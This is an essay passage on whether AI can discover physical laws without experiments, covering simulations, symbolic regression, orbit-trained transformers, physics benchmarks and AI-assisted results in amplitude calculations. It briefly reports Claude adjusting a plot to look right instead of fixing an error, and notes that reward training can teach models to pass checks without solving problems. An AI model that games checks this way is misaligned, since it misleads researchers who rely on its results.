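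A trained network is faster than a step-by-step simulation but less reliable outside its training range. For pendulum swings of up to 10°, the time of a swing varies by less than 0.2 per cent, so a network trained on those swings could fit its data almost perfectly by treating the time as constant. At 90° its answer would be about 15 per cent too short. The step-by-step simulation gets both cases right because the law it uses holds at every angle.

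In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues found the same thing with storms. They removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of a neural weather model, which then badly underestimated a storm of the most severe category. The model did better when its training data included strong storms from a different ocean, so networks can generalize to some extent. Astronomers faced a similar difficulty with a black hole merger detected in November 2023. The black holes appear to have been spinning at 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum possible rate. Few simulations cover such fast spins, and different fitted models gave noticeably different masses.

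This is a serious weakness for new physics, because the interesting cases are usually ones nobody has seen. A network trained only on a simulation also inherits that simulation's assumptions. One trained on measurements can do better, since the data may reflect processes that the simulation's programmers left out or got wrong. GraphCast beat the leading conventional weather forecast on most measures partly for this reason, but it depended on decades of weather measurements.

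### Whether a simulation is a kind of experiment

Philosophers disagree about how much simulations and experiments have in common. Francesco Guala argued in 2002 that they differ in their materials. An experiment involves the same kinds of causes as the part of the world it studies, while a simulation resembles its subject only in form. A computer modelling a storm, for example, contains no wind or rain. Mary Morgan argued in 2005 that a simulation can surprise the person who built it, but an experiment can also confound researchers by producing a result their theory cannot explain.

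Wendy Parker replied in 2009 that a simulation does involve an experiment on a physical object, the programmed computer. She also argued that the system being studied must resemble its target in the respects relevant to the question, which need not include being made of the same material. A good computer model is much more useful for forecasting tomorrow's weather than a laboratory tank of air and water, although the tank contains the right material. Eric Winsberg also rejects the idea that experiments are always more reliable than simulations. In his view, the two differ in what justifies the researcher's conclusions. Someone running a simulation relies on knowing how to build good models of the system, while an experimenter relies on other reasons for thinking that the object in the laboratory can stand in for the one outside.

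Claus Beisbart and John Norton (2012) argue that even simulations that use random numbers are inferences. The computer works through a very long argument from premises about the laws and starting conditions, and it cannot reach a conclusion that the premises do not support. This extends Norton's view of thought experiments. Parker could answer that someone still has to observe the computer's output and check that the machine worked, but the same is true of multiplying with a pocket calculator, and that does not make multiplication experimental.

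Much of this dispute is about words, but Morgan's distinction between surprising and confounding results is useful for judging what AI could do. Fermi and his colleagues were surprised by their chain of springs, but the result cast no doubt on Newton's laws. Wu's result confounded theorists because it contradicted a principle they had built into all their theories. An AI that only ran simulations could get any number of surprising results like Fermi's, but it could not get a confounding one like Wu's.

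Parker is right that experimenters also need simulations. BaBar's physicists needed simulated collisions to work out which events their detector would miss. But they also used real collisions to correct the simulation, and so discovered that Phokhara's predictions were wrong.

### Laws that fit on a postcard

The boldest case for simulation is that physicists already know the equation governing electrons and atomic nuclei, which make up everyday matter. The equation is short, but in principle it determines the properties of every metal, plastic and drug. Dirac made essentially this claim in 1929, when he wrote that physicists already knew the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry, and that the equations were just too hard to solve. If so, an experiment on a material is a substitute for a calculation, and a sufficiently powerful computer would make the experiment unnecessary.

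The argument has impressive support. In the 1960s, Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule, and their value was about one part in ten thousand higher than the one Gerhard Herzberg had measured. Herzberg repeated the measurement with better equipment and found that the calculation was right.

But a hydrogen molecule has only two electrons. In 2000 Robert Laughlin and David Pines pointed out that nobody can solve the Schrödinger equation accurately for more than about ten particles, and they argued that no computer ever will for large numbers. They also noted that experimenters, not people solving the equation, discovered phenomena such as superconductivity. For a large piece of metal, experiment does more than save labour, because the calculation could not finish before the stars burn out. In an experiment, the 10²³ electrons in a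 lump of mercury do not slow its transition to superconductivity.

Laughlin and Pines go too far if they mean that only experiment can help. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer found a simple description of how electrons pair up that explained most of what experimenters had measured in superconductors, without following 10²³ electrons one at a time. An AI might find similar shortcuts for other materials, and each one could replace much laboratory work. It would be hard to know whether a shortcut was sound without testing it on real materials, though exact calculations for small systems could partly check it.

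Even unlimited computing would not make every measurement unnecessary, because the laws of physics do not specify a system's starting conditions. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus increases the number of mobile electrons at room temperature several million times. To predict how a particular chip will behave, an engineer therefore has to measure its impurities or control them during manufacture. Designing materials depends less on such measurements, because a computer could work out the effect of any given level of impurity.

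The known laws of fundamental physics are incomplete. They do not explain dark matter or quantum gravity, and a simulation cannot include a law that nobody has proposed. An AI could propose and simulate a hundred candidate laws, but it would still need observations to choose between them.

The argument also assumes that the known laws hold for everyday matter, which people know only from experiments. This knowledge is now secure enough for chemists to rely on. But in 1900 physicists relied on Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations, and a perfect simulation based on those laws would have been badly wrong about the radiation in a hot oven.

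### Quantum computers

In 1981 Feynman suggested simulating quantum systems with a computer that is itself a quantum system, since ordinary computers struggle with the task. The basic parts of such a computer, *qubits*, are controllable objects with two states. Fifty qubits can hold the state of fifty two-level particles, which an ordinary computer would need 18 petabytes of memory to store.

A quantum computer would avoid some of this computation but not all of it. Measuring fifty qubits gives fifty binary digits, not the 2⁵⁰ numbers that describe their state, so physicists have to repeat the calculation many times to estimate an average. Qubits also make frequent errors, and correcting them takes many physical qubits for each reliable one. In 2021 Joonho Lee and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with about four million qubits could calculate the energy of a molecular cluster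 that bacteria use to make fertiliser from air in around four days. Later designs need fewer qubits, though still far more than the machines of that time had. Computer scientists also have good reasons to think that finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary system is hard even for a quantum computer.

Quantum computers would be most useful for questions where the postcard argument is already strongest, such as how electrons behave in complicated molecules and perhaps in copper oxides. They would not provide new laws, because the programmer would still have to choose which laws to simulate.

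A quantum computer is, however, a physical experiment in the sense that it can test quantum mechanics itself. Some physicists suspect that the theory breaks down for sufficiently large systems. If it does, a big enough machine might give wrong answers that no ordinary fault could explain, and its builders would learn something about nature that they had not programmed into it.

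## Controlled tests of whether AI can find physical laws

Simulations can also test AI. A programmer chooses the laws of a simulated world, so they can give an AI the simulation's output and check whether it finds those laws. Old data can be used the same way, because we know which laws physicists eventually found in them. In both cases, a success is less impressive the more people supplied along with the data.

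### Symbolic regression

*Symbolic regression* is an automated search for a formula that fits data. An early example is BACON, a program that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon and others. BACON looked for combinations of measured quantities that stay constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. The table shows how applying these rules to planetary data leads to Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the Sun (D, with the Earth's distance as 1) to its period (P, in years).

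| Quantity | Earth | Jupiter | Saturn | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 5.20 | 9.54 | |
| P | 1 | 11.86 | 29.46 | Rises with D, so divide D by P |
| D/P | 1 | 0.438 | 0.324 | Falls as D rises, so multiply the two |
| D²/P | 1 | 2.28 | 3.09 | Rises as D/P falls, so multiply the two |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Constant |

BACON needs only three steps to find the law that Kepler spent years searching for, but its programmers had already picked out the two relevant columns of data. Kepler had also tried to explain the planets' distances with nested geometric solids, and a rule for multiplying columns would not have led him to try something else.

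In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published a program called AI Feynman and tested it on 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures. It found all of them, while the best earlier software found 71. For each equation, they gave the program a table of numbers calculated from the equation, with one column for each variable and no irrelevant columns. They also supplied the units of each variable, which rule out most formulas at once.

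In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues came closer to a real discovery. They trained a neural network on 30 years of motion in the solar system, then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's inverse-square law from the trained network. Training also produced estimates of the masses of the planets and moons. But the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, and their data came from a NASA service that uses the known laws of gravity to calculate where the planets were.

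### A model trained on planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a machine far fewer hints. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote out the planets' positions as 20 billion *tokens*, the small units of data that a language model processes. They trained a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position for solar systems outside its training data.

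Kepler could also predict orbits without a theory of forces, so the researchers looked for signs that the network had learned Newton's mechanics. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends only on its present state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers retrained the network on 100 small data sets, each built from a simple function of that state, and checked how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This network often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

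The researchers also retrained the network to predict forces directly, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest badly. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance r. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the cosines probably mean only that the network's predictions followed no simple law. Symbolic regression on the predictions of a comparison model that received the true state gave Newton's law in all five samples.

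An orbit does not reveal the mass of a light planet, so the orbit alone cannot determine the force. But Vafa and colleagues also gave the network two true values of the force from each test system, which is enough to work out the missing constant. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. The formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

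Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the 2025 study recorded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the network and found that it had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances between planet and star, the network couldn't learn a force that depends on them.

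They trained new networks on ordinary coordinates instead. Small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training. They then tested how accurately they could read the orbit's shape and the force from the network's internal activity. The table gives the results on a scale where 1 is perfect.

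| Past positions the network could see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long memory, the network learned something like Kepler's ellipses. With only two positions it learned something like Newton's force. Two positions are enough because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

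The network cannot fit an ellipse to two points, so it has to work out the acceleration.

Transformers can therefore learn forces, but this success also relied on people who knew the answer. Liu and colleagues limited the network's memory to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. Every star in their data had the same mass. The same limit would not have worked in the earlier study, where the stars' masses varied tenfold, because two positions reveal a planet's speed but not how strongly its star pulls. Networks with longer memories predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's laws over Newton's.

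### ALBERT and the top quark

ALBERT, a program described by Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data*, proposes whole theories of particles and forces. It learned in three stages:

1. A small transformer, with 25 million parameters, learned to write theories in a formal language of about 200 symbols by studying 100,000 randomly generated examples. The grammar of this language allows only theories that obey special relativity and the basic rules of quantum field theory.
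2. The researchers rewarded it for theories that passed three checks. Quantum corrections must not spoil a theory's symmetries, its forces must be weak enough for the usual calculations to work, and it must not contain new charged particles so light that experimenters would already have seen them.
3. Standard physics software calculated the mass of the W boson, which carries the weak force, in each surviving theory. The researchers rewarded theories that matched the value measured at LEP, CERN's previous electron–positron collider, which was 80.447 ± 0.042 GeV.

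The researchers gave ALBERT the three forces of the Standard Model and the particles known before 1990, which left out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. ALBERT generated 320 candidates. Six distinct theories passed, and all six contained the top quark. ALBERT estimated the quark's mass at 178.9 ± 5.0 GeV, compared with the modern value of 172.5 GeV. The whole process took under an hour on a single chip. The network was not trained on any physics texts, so it could not have memorized the answer.

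However, the result came mostly from the checks. For particles arranged in the usual way, the first check amounts to requiring that the electric charges in each family add up to zero, counting each quark three times because quarks come in three varieties called colours. The lightest family contains the electron (−1), its neutrino (0), the up quark (+2/3) and the down quark (−1/3), and −1 + 0 + 3 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 0. In the heaviest family, ALBERT started with only the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, and the bottom quark, whose charges add up to −1 + 3 × (−1/3) = −2. A quark with charge +2/3, counted three times, adds the missing 2. Physicists expected a top quark for much the same reason, years before LEP opened.

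ALBERT used the W boson's mass only to estimate the masses of the missing particles, and one number can't determine the masses of both the top quark and the Higgs boson. The quoted uncertainty of 5 GeV is the spread among 100 runs of ALBERT's search for the best fit, and the uncertainty due to the measurement is larger. Raising the top quark's mass by 1 GeV raises the predicted W mass by only about 0.006 GeV, so an uncertainty of 0.042 GeV in the measured W mass leaves the top quark's mass uncertain by about 7 GeV either way, even if the Higgs boson's mass is known. The W measurement was a preliminary one from 2002, seven years after experimenters found the top quark. LEP's final value was 80.376 GeV, which would lower the estimate for the top quark by roughly 12 GeV if nothing else changed.

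Alexander and colleagues call ALBERT's result "genuine theoretical reasoning". It is at least a fast and reproducible version of what physicists did when they used LEP's data to estimate the top quark's mass before anyone had observed one. But ALBERT could not have changed the framework it worked in. The researchers fixed the three forces in advance, and ALBERT's vocabulary included a ready-made symbol for the value of the Standard Model's Higgs field in empty space. ALBERT could not propose a theory that its grammar cannot express, such as one that includes gravity.

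### Invented physical worlds

Language models have read many physics textbooks, so a model that produces Newton's laws may simply be remembering them. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gets around this by describing worlds with different laws. Each model worked through four stages:

1. Read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and propose the smallest set of rules that explains them.
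2. Rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. Predict what happens in new situations.
4. Look for mistakes in the earlier stages.

Each stage began in a fresh session, in which the model saw only its own earlier written answers. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "friction" that could bring in ordinary physics. Two language models marked the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. To pass, a model had to get through the first three stages, and in two of the worlds its rules also had to form a tidy, economical set. The table shows how many of its five attempts each model passed.

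| World | Main rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | Heavier bodies fall faster, and a pushed cart stops when the pushing does | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent per second | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first world, Gemini wrongly inferred F = ma from the observations in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions every time, and it failed three attempts only because of untidiness. If tidiness is ignored, the models passed 9 of 15 attempts. That is a fairly good result for a law that contradicts almost everything about motion in their training data. However, the observations nearly stated the rule. For example, one was that a block is already moving at its full speed the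 instant a steady pull begins.

Aristotle's mechanics is in the models' training data, but usually as an example of a mistake. Some failures on Aristotle's mechanics were about wording. Claude lost marks for writing that a body "speeds up, slows down, or holds steady", because none of the observations described a change of speed during a fall. It also lost marks for mentioning the standard answer in order to say it would not use it. The test therefore partly measures how strictly a model keeps to a restricted vocabulary.

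Decay World was the hardest. The models had to infer that a spring, a cup of hot liquid, a spinning top and an orbiting marble all run down at the same rate, and use that rate to predict new cases. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. Most of the errors came from applying ordinary physics. For example, a spring that starts with swings of 10 cm should be down to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Applying the decay rate of 1 per cent per second to the spring's energy instead of its swing gives 6.1 cm, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing.

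Some of these errors may come from a flaw in the puzzle. Zhang kept the rest of ordinary mechanics, in which a body speeds up as it sinks to a lower orbit. Its speed cannot also shrink by 1 per cent per second, so a careful solver could reasonably be unsure which quantities the rule covers. Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, all of which now have stronger successors.

These tests also spare the models much of a physicist's work. Someone would need a perfectly smooth track inside a vacuum chamber to produce Decay World's observation of the spring. Zhang could simply state the result, but in a real unfamiliar world somebody would have to think of the experiment and build it.

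### Training a model on the physics of 1911

Training a model only on text from before a discovery, like testing it in an invented world, is a way to stop it from remembering the answer. Zhang describes such a test, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in early 2026. Researchers would give an AI all knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity on its own, as Einstein had by 1915.

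The test requires a *time-limited language model*, one trained only on text written before a chosen date. A team at the University of Zurich has built a family of these called Ranke-4B. Each has four billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text, and the earliest cutoff is 1913. Alec Radford, Nick Levine and David Duvenaud have worked on a larger model called talkie, whose training text runs to the end of 1930. That cutoff is much too late for Hassabis's test, because newspapers were already writing about Einstein in the 1920s.

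If a model like Ranke-4B failed the test, it would be hard to know why. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many as Ranke-4B. Models with little training data are worse at reasoning in general, so a failure might have nothing to do with relativity. Physics is also a tiny part of what survives from before 1911, and software that reads scanned pages often garbles equations. Much of what Einstein needed was not in English. For example, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita wrote their 1900 paper setting out the mathematics of curved spaces in French. A fair test would first check that the model can do the ordinary physics of 1910, such as calculating an orbit from Newton's laws.

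A success would be suspicious because later knowledge can leak into the training data. Libraries misdate books, and new editions of old works carry modern introductions and footnotes. Researchers also have to teach the model to answer questions, and if they use a modern language model to write the practice conversations, those may contain modern physics. Asking the model about events after its cut-off catches some leaks, but it could miss a single footnote about curved spacetime.

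The wording of the question can also leak the answer. Asking for a theory in which gravity is geometry gives the model the main idea of general relativity. Even asking for a replacement for Newton's theory reveals that the theory needs replacing, which most physicists in 1911 did not believe.

The choice of cutoff date matters most. Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea that started general relativity, in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 would already have it in its training data. The model would still have to find the right mathematics and avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by almost three years, which would be a remarkable achievement. But testing whether it could come up with the equivalence principle itself would require training data that stops before 1907.

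### Whether a language model can make Einstein's leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that current language models could not have come up with Einstein's equivalence principle. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from premises, and induction generalises from many cases. *Abduction* proposes a new explanation for something surprising. He argues that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but that neither could have produced the principle. It was a premise of the new theory, so Einstein could not deduce it. And because Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data, a model trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct.

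Zahavy thinks Einstein made the leap by imagining what someone in free fall or in an accelerating box would feel. He calls a language model "structurally incapable" of doing the same because it has only words. He suggests an AI might manage it if it could act inside a realistic simulated world, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

Zahavy concedes that a modern language model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity and calculate Mercury's orbit. He also thinks current systems could in principle find mistakes like Einstein's by dropping assumptions one at a time. If he is right about this, AI could already save theorists years of work once someone has had the initial idea.

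Zahavy's argument that they could not have the idea themselves is weaker. The paper reports no experiments. It cites Vafa and colleagues as evidence that models learn shortcuts instead of laws, but Liu and colleagues showed a month later that this failure came partly from how the positions were labelled. Zahavy also accepts that the ARC puzzles, which involve inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, but leading language models already solve most of the original puzzles. So his case now depends mostly on the claim that physics requires imagined sensation.

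That claim is doubtful. Einstein had never stood in a box accelerating through empty space, but he knew that all bodies fall at the same rate and could work out in words what someone in the box would see. If Norton is right that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, a language model can write them. Zahavy could reply that the hard part is thinking of the box at all, when there are so many other things to imagine. But more attempts and better judgement could make that search easier, and its difficulty gives no reason to think a machine without a body must fail.

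Zahavy also understates how many clues there were. By 1915 the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was about nine times its estimated uncertainty. Zahavy also thinks an AI could notice that Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity, much as it notices a bug in a program. Particle physicists later found a route to Einstein's equations that starts from that conflict and does not assume the equivalence principle. It uses ideas about fields that nobody had in 1907, but it shows that Einstein's route was not the only one.

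None of the tests above required an idea as far from existing physics as the equivalence principle was, so they cannot settle the question. They suggest, though, that current models have trouble abandoning familiar physics. Gemini kept using F = ma even when the observations contradicted it, and Einstein had to give up assumptions about space and time that were far better supported than F = ma was in that test.

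### What a rediscovery can show

If a model trained on text from before 1907 produced general relativity, this would show that the data people had by then were enough for that model to find the theory, but it would not show that the model needed no data, because its training text would include all the evidence that Einstein used.

Researchers could learn more by removing evidence from a model's training data, which they could not have done with Einstein's memory. If they deleted every mention of Mercury's anomaly, a good model might still list Einstein's theory and Nordström's simpler one as candidates, but it should not be confident of Einstein's. If it were, the most likely explanation would be that information had leaked into its training data. Removing the experiments that found that all bodies fall at the same rate would show how much the model relied on them.

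Rediscovery also differs from discovery because someone already knows the answer. ALBERT produced six theories, and its designers could tell it was on the right track because they knew that the top quark exists. Zhang could check the models' rules against the actual rules of the invented worlds. The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained a mistake in the first three stages, the model's review reported none. An AI looking for an unknown law would have no known answer to check against, so it would have to test its proposals against measurements it had not already used, and for some laws nobody has made those measurements yet.

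## What AI systems have done in theoretical physics so far

In 2026 AI systems went beyond rediscovering known results and began to solve physics problems with no published answer, including a few that nobody had solved. They worked within existing theories, and none of the results below required a new measurement.

### Fifty unpublished problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research problems contributed by specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. The problems were meant to have definite answers that nobody could guess or look up. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would take much longer. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own papers so that it gave a new answer.

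One problem asks when information starts to escape from a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in a spacetime with four dimensions. An earlier paper had studied the same question in five. A solver has to find the paper, rework its equations for one dimension fewer, and solve them on a computer without the program failing where some terms become infinite. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

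Chandra and colleagues gave the problems to five *agents*, meaning language models with software that lets them use tools, for example to run programs. Each agent attempted all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without. The agents had to give numerical answers, because a formula can take many equivalent forms, which makes it harder to grade automatically.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
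|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list prices |

Losing web search made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. One uses notation that a person could not interpret without its source paper. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. (GLM did better without the web mainly because, with it, the agent made an early sign error that spread through a set of linked problems.)

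The weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would have spotted. Gemini and GLM, for example, found the paper on black strings and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra failed additional problems without web search, including two that it wrongly rejected as impossible.

Each agent had only one run in each condition, so small differences in the scores could be due to chance. Even if the problems are representative, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 90 per cent.

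At first Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. That is impressive, but such checks happen only when an agent and an expert disagree. If both had made the same mistake, the agent would have got credit for it. Shared mistakes were possible partly because some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems.

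One problem described by Chandra and colleagues gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. No agent solved it. The person who set the problem could start from the equation, while the agents had to work backwards from the curve. Of the problems in the paper, this comes closest to finding a law in data. But the intended solution also involves some play on the wording of the question, so the failure is weak evidence that agents are bad at such tasks.

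### Longer research tasks

*Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes PRL-Bench, a test of 100 tasks adapted from papers in *Physical Review Letters*, excluding those that were mainly experimental. Experts estimated that each task would take a specialised PhD student more than six hours to reproduce. One task, about electrons in layered graphene, is to prove that the energy levels come in identical pairs and then confirm this numerically.

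They also built an agent called PhysMaster, which explores several complete solutions to a task instead of committing to one. A "critic", which is another copy of the language model, grades each solution. PhysMaster then chooses which one to develop further by calculating a score for each:

score = Q/N + C√(ln(P + 1)/N).

Q is the total of the grades a solution and its revisions have received, N is how often PhysMaster has visited the solution, P is how often it has visited the solution's parent, and C sets how strongly to favour rarely visited solutions. If C is 1 and P is 10, a solution visited nine times with an average grade of 0.6 scores 1.12, and one visited once with a grade of 0.5 scores 2.05. PhysMaster would develop the second, which makes it less likely to get stuck on an early idea that only looked good.

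The best overall score on PRL-Bench was 51 out of 100, from PhysMaster running GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 45 in a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and 49 in Codex, the software that ran Astra in TheoPhysEval. PhysMaster helped mostly by reducing how often the model left out something the task had asked for. Such omissions caused about 51 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures in the simple loop and 38 per cent with PhysMaster, while the share caused by mistakes in the derivations rose.

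Differences in the models and the grading, as well as in the length of the tasks, could explain the gap between the scores of 98 and 51 per cent, so the scores don't establish that agents can do short calculations but not research. GPT-5.4 is an older model than Astra, and PRL-Bench gives no partial credit for a checklist item and uses GPT-5.4 itself as the judge. The agents on PRL-Bench also had no web search, although that made little difference in TheoPhysEval. Running Astra on PRL-Bench would show how much of the gap is due to the length of the tasks.

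### Who did what in three results

Benchmarks use problems that someone has already solved. Physicists have also used AI to get new results, and the amount of human help has varied widely.

One result is a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists predict the outcome of a collision by calculating *scattering amplitudes*, numbers whose squared size gives the probability of each outcome. Even in the simplest approximation, an amplitude for six gluons involves 220 diagrams and one for ten gluons involves more than ten million, yet the final formula is sometimes very short.

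Each gluon spins either along its direction of motion or against it. Physicists had generally assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon spins differently from the rest. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) describes an exception, in which the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This requires either momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time, so it cannot happen in ordinary spacetime.

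Andrew Strominger of Harvard chose a problem about gluons and worked on it with three other physicists and AI. The physicists had worked out cases with a few gluons but had no general formula. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed one, and that a more powerful internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week going through the proof, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. They could also check the formula against known rules. For example, as one gluon's energy approaches zero, the formula for n gluons must become the formula for n − 1, multiplied by a known factor.

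Alex Lupsasca, one of the four, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. He works for OpenAI, so he had an interest in making that claim. Strominger said the physicists might have found the trick the next day, or never, so it is also hard to know how much time the AI saved.

Matthew Schwartz, also at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 much more closely on a calculation about the *C-parameter*, which measures how widely particles spread after an electron and a positron collide, from 0 for two narrow jets to 1 for an even spread in all directions. The simplest calculation that gives any spread has three outgoing particles, which cannot produce a value above 0.75. The prediction therefore drops suddenly at 0.75, and the corrections there become too large for the usual methods. Schwartz wanted a formula that adds up the largest of these corrections. *Blueprint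 for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) lists a calculation of this kind, along with formulas for gluons, among early results from AI working as a supervised assistant.

Schwartz gave only written instructions, and Claude handled the files. By his account, the paper took two weeks instead of about a year and went through more than a hundred drafts. But Claude took a central formula from a different problem without adapting it, and at one point it adjusted a plot to look right instead of finding the mistake. Schwartz noticed these problems because he knew the subject well. He could check the result against simulated collisions, and it could also be tested against existing measurements of the C-parameter from earlier colliders.

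People were much less involved in the third result. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on scattering amplitudes, challenged AI companies to solve an open problem in his old field with the computing power an academic could afford. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation. He thought he could judge how hard a computation was, whereas it is difficult to judge how hard an idea was to find.

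The problem came from *planar N = 4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Physicists use the simplified theory to try out new methods. They make an amplitude more precise by adding corrections called *loops*, and each additional loop makes the calculation far larger. Most calculations for real particles stop at two or three loops. For six particles in the simplified theory, Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory and his collaborators extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023.

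Two physicists at Anthropic asked Claude which of von Hippel's problems it was most likely to solve, according to Peter Woit's blog post *Some HEP-TH News*. They then asked it in one sentence to calculate the amplitude at nine loops, and after that mostly told it to keep going. Claude used a method that Dixon's group had developed, which works rather like a sudoku. ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录* describes one of Claude's two routes to the answer, which went roughly as follows:

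1. Start with a related but simpler quantity, and write it as a combination of every function that could appear in it, each with an unknown coefficient. At nine loops there are about 1.85 million unknowns, too many for the computer's memory.
2. Use known symmetries to work out part of the answer in advance, which leaves 76,000 unknowns.
3. Require the answer to behave as physics says it must in special cases. Each requirement gives equations that the coefficients have to satisfy.
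4. Solve the equations with whole numbers, to avoid rounding errors, until only one solution remains.
5. Convert that solution into the amplitude with a relation called antipodal duality.

The other route applied the method directly to the amplitude. 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that the two routes agreed on more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. Dixon received the result on 1 September. According to ITHome's account of his addendum to von Hippel's article, he confirmed it after two weeks of checks. He said the calculation had also verified his group's earlier work. On 17 September a group led by Song He in Beijing published much of the same result. They had designed their calculation themselves and used GPT-6 for some of the constraints.

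Anthropic paid von Hippel for his article. He writes in a blog post, *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), that the company did not change his conclusions, but that he hasn't seen the logs of Claude's work. Since the model was publicly available, other physicists will soon find out if Anthropic exaggerated. Each route cost between one and two thousand dollars, at least 90 per cent of which paid for the language model rather than the calculation.

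Von Hippel had expected that nobody could reach nine loops on an academic budget without a new technique. Claude did it with the known technique. This is evidence that AI can carry out a long calculation with little room for error, but not that it can invent a new technique. The theory describes no real particles, and no measurement could test the amplitude. Woit notes that it has no practical application, and that some theorists want such results mainly as clues to a different formulation of the theory.

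### Feedback without a laboratory

The gluon formula and the nine-loop amplitude have no connection to any experiment, which is partly why AI could find them so quickly. Fleming and colleagues call formal theory, the most mathematical part of theoretical physics, a natural testing ground for autonomous AI because a computer can generate the data and check the conclusions. A model can test an idea and, if it fails, move on to another within minutes, while a theorist who wants to know what the next collider will find has to wait until the late 2040s.

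Quick checks also help in training, where developers give a model problems with checkable answers and reward it for correct ones. Fleming and colleagues credit this method with rapid advances in agents' abilities, but they also associate it with cheating. A model can learn to pass a check without solving the problem, and a plot adjusted to look right is a small example.

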